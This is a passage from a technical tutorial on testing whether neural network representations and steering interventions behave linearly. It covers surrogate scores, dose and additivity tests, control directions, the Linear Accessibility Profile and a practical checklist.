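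Lee and colleagues object more generally that rejecting a null hypothesis in such tests rules out only that hypothesis, and that nobody knows what activations would look like if a network did not represent concepts linearly. A significant result shows that the labels and activations have some linear relation, but not that a linear description is adequate or better than a curved one.

### Linear surrogates

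For linear response, the broadest test asks how well one linear function reproduces a network's output over a whole dataset. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fits a linear surrogate g to the predictions of a network f and defines the linearity score as

λ(f) = 1 − (average squared difference between f and g) / (variance of f)

One test is to fit a linear surrogate to the network's outputs with a single linear regression and compute the surrogate's R² against the network. A high R² means that the network behaves almost linearly on average, but there can still be regions where it does not. For a network that predicts California house prices, the R² was about 0.65 on the incomes used for training and 0.289 on the lowest tenth of incomes.

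A high score also doesn't mean that the surrogate has captured what makes the network useful. On medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92, but the surrogate explained only 67% of the variance in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear regression.

The direction of this gap makes sense, but its size is suspicious. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same data, the 11-point gap would have to come from network errors that are linear in the inputs. The network's total error is only 13% of the variance, so a linear correction would raise its R² to 0.98. That is hard to believe for insurance costs, so some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or evaluated the models.

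### Dose tests

A dose test checks whether the response is linear along one direction. The researcher intervenes at several strengths, or doses, fits a line to some of the results and uses it to predict the rest. The doses should include zero, both signs and the full range that the researcher intends to use. Each dose requires a separate run for every prompt, so eight doses on 100 prompts take 800 runs.

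The choice of held-out doses determines what the test can show. In their ablation study, Ahmad and colleagues held out values between the fitted ones, which tests only interpolation. Someone who wants to justify a large dose should fit the line to small doses and hold out the largest.

Ahmad and colleagues also report that adding a quadratic term changed their slopes by less than the standard error. This is weaker evidence of linearity than it appears, because a quadratic term barely affects the slope when doses are symmetric around zero. For example, if the response is x + x² and the doses are −1, 0 and 1, the fitted slope is 1 with or without the quadratic term. The number to check is therefore the size of the quadratic term itself.

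A straight line can also result from the model's architecture. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers. In one reward model, the reward rose almost perfectly linearly as the coefficient on an added "agreement" direction went from −2 to 2. The paper takes this as a strong signal that the model represents the concept linearly. However, for all five concepts with published slopes, the slope was 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and the weights that compute the reward. One would expect this pattern if the added vector affected the reward mostly through that final weighted sum. In that case, a random direction would also produce a straight line, so the result would be little evidence of how the model represents agreement.

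### Additivity tests

A dose test along one direction can't detect interactions with another. To test additivity, the researcher measures the change in output g for two interventions, separately and together, and computes

interaction = g(a + b) − g(a) − g(b)

One test is to intervene on two directions separately and then together, and subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect. The result is zero if the effects add up. Each pair takes three interventions per prompt, and 20 directions already make 190 pairs, so testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute.

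Suppose an attention score is the product of a query that starts at 3 and a key that starts at 1. Each unit of direction a adds 2 to the query, and each unit of direction b adds 1 to the key.

| Intervention | Query | Key | Score | Change | Sum of separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | |
| a, dose 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | |
| a, dose 2 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 | |
| b, dose 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | |
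| b, dose 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | |
| Both, dose 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Both, dose 2 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 18 | 10 |

Both dose tests pass because doubling the dose of a or b exactly doubles its effect. The additivity test fails, with an interaction of 2 at dose 1 and 8 at dose 2. Doubling both doses quadruples the interaction, so a test at small doses may miss an effect that dominates at large ones.

Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel when averaged. At doses of 1 for a and −1 for b, the key is 0 and the score falls by 3, compared with a predicted fall of 1, so the interaction is −2. Averaging this with the interaction of 2 at dose 1 gives zero, so researchers should average the absolute values. In this example, a dose test along the combined direction a + b would also have revealed the nonlinearity, because the changes of 0, 7 and 18 don't lie on a line.

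Some researchers test whether the steering vectors add, rather than whether their effects do. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes one such test, which uses a vector for each of two traits and a vector for their combination. It finds the weighted sum of the two trait vectors that is closest to the combination vector, then compares the remainder with the remainders for an unrelated vector and for random noise. A small remainder supports additive encoding, but it is not evidence of linear response. In the attention example, the effects of a and b don't add even though the vectors add exactly.

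Additivity matters in practice when steering vectors are combined. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, a 2026 paper on steering towards several preferences at once, reports that traits became weaker as more vectors were added. By the fourth trait, most methods of combining the vectors produced no trait expression or a negative effect. Interactions between the vectors may not be the only cause, because the total intervention also grows. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2. Steering with a single vector of length 2 would help separate the two explanations.

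### Controls and exact measurements

An intervention can change the output just because it disturbs the model. The usual control is to intervene with a random direction of the same length. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses both this control and a second one, which replaces an activation with itself. That replacement should change nothing, so any effect points to a fault in the code. The study also chose its layers on 128 questions, tested them on 512 others, and counted a result only if patching worked in both directions.

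A random direction is a weak control for a steering vector. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 0.016, so adding it barely changes the activation along most of the directions the model uses. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes a stricter control, a vector for a competing concept made in the same way. If both vectors come from instructions to follow an ethical framework, comparing them cancels any effect of being given an instruction at all and leaves the effect of the particular framework.

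This control is less sensitive when the two vectors are nearly parallel, because they will have similar effects whatever the model does with the concepts. If their cosine similarity is c and the response is linear, the comparison detects only √((1 − c)/2) of the effect of an equally large step along their difference. At c = 0.9 that is 22%, so the researcher should report c alongside the result.

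For fast estimates such as attribution patching, the best check is to run the exact intervention on a random sample of components. If none of 60 randomly chosen estimates is badly wrong, the researcher can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the estimates are badly wrong. A sample of this size could still miss a single important attention head, so it also makes sense to run the exact intervention on the top-ranked components. The second-order reliability score can help choose further components to check.

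### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Testing every layer by steering is slow. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a cheaper forecast called the Linear Accessibility Profile. Its main part is the accuracy of the logit lens, which reads an earlier layer through the output matrix:

A_lin = share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token is the correct answer

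This needs no training and adds about 10% to the compute needed to run the prompts. The profile has two other parts. One is the gap between A_lin and the accuracy of an MLP that adjusts the activation before the output matrix is applied. The other measures how strongly small random changes to the activation affect the output, since steering tends to work poorly where that sensitivity is high.

Billa tested the forecast on 24 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". For each family, Billa computed a difference-of-means vector at every layer, added it to prompts with the other answer, and recorded the largest rise in the target word's probability. The table gives the rank correlation between this rise and the family's highest A_lin at any layer, with the number of families in brackets.

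| Model | All families | Families with A_lin above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 are high partly because both numbers are close to zero in some families. Without those families, the forecast is still good in three models but only moderate in Pythia and Gemma. The forecast also depends on comparing similar tasks. Across a mixed set of tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.

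Billa suggests not steering if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer, and says steering is likely to be viable if A_lin exceeds 0.1. Even above 0.1, the effect can be small. In Gemma, the family for plants and animals had the second-highest A_lin, 0.489, but steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.038. For odd and even numbers, A_lin was 0.265 and the effect was 0.006, because the steering vector hardly favoured the word "odd".

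The profile can also help in choosing which layer to steer. In Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin, excluding the last layer, gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect on all five of the broader tasks that Billa examined. But always steering at the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement, gave 79–100% of the best possible effect. Both A_lin and the effect of steering increase with depth, and much of the benefit may come from avoiding the middle layers, where steering did almost nothing on these tasks.

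Billa divides the possible results into three regimes:

- If the MLP's accuracy is low, the layer does not yet represent the concept, and no steering method can work there.
- If the MLP's accuracy is high but A_lin is low, the concept is present in a non-linear form. A difference of means will fail, but a non-linear method might succeed.
- If A_lin is high, a difference of means should work.

The middle regime is the least secure, because A_lin measures only whether an answer lines up with the output matrix. A low score could mean, as in Nadaf's experiments, that the concept lies along a straight direction that the matrix doesn't read. Billa's own results suggest that this happens. An ordinary linear probe scored above 93% at every layer of Gemma, including the early layers where A_lin was zero. At one layer, a trained linear correction called the tuned lens raised accuracy on geography questions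 from 0.26 to 0.70. A low A_lin is therefore a reason to expect trouble with steering at that layer, but it doesn't prove that the encoding is non-linear.

The MLP's accuracy may also overstate how much information the model's activations contain. The MLP reached 100% on the geography questions, although Gemma itself answered only 60% correctly. The MLP had trained on most of the prompts, so it had probably learned some of the answers instead of finding them in the activations.

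A low A_lin does not always rule out steering, since some of Nadaf's vectors worked even though the lens could not read the answer at any layer. Billa's tests cover only single-token answers, and the forecast has not been tested at the same scale on broader behaviour such as sycophancy.

### A checklist

In rough order of cost:

1. Write down the model, layer, feature, dataset and tolerance, and whether the claim is about reading the concept or about the model's use of it.
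2. To steer towards a one-token answer, compute A_lin at every layer.
3. Train a linear probe. Keep related examples in the same fold, and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels and an untrained network.
4. Train a small MLP probe on the same data. Investigate a gap above 0.03, and ignore the gap if both probes are near chance.
5. Replace an activation with itself, then measure the response at several doses. Hold out the largest doses, and compare the results with random and competing directions.
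6. For a claim about use, project the direction out as well.
7. Before combining interventions, test the important pairs for additivity at the doses intended for use.
8. Before relying on cheap estimates, run exact interventions on a random sample and on the top-ranked components.
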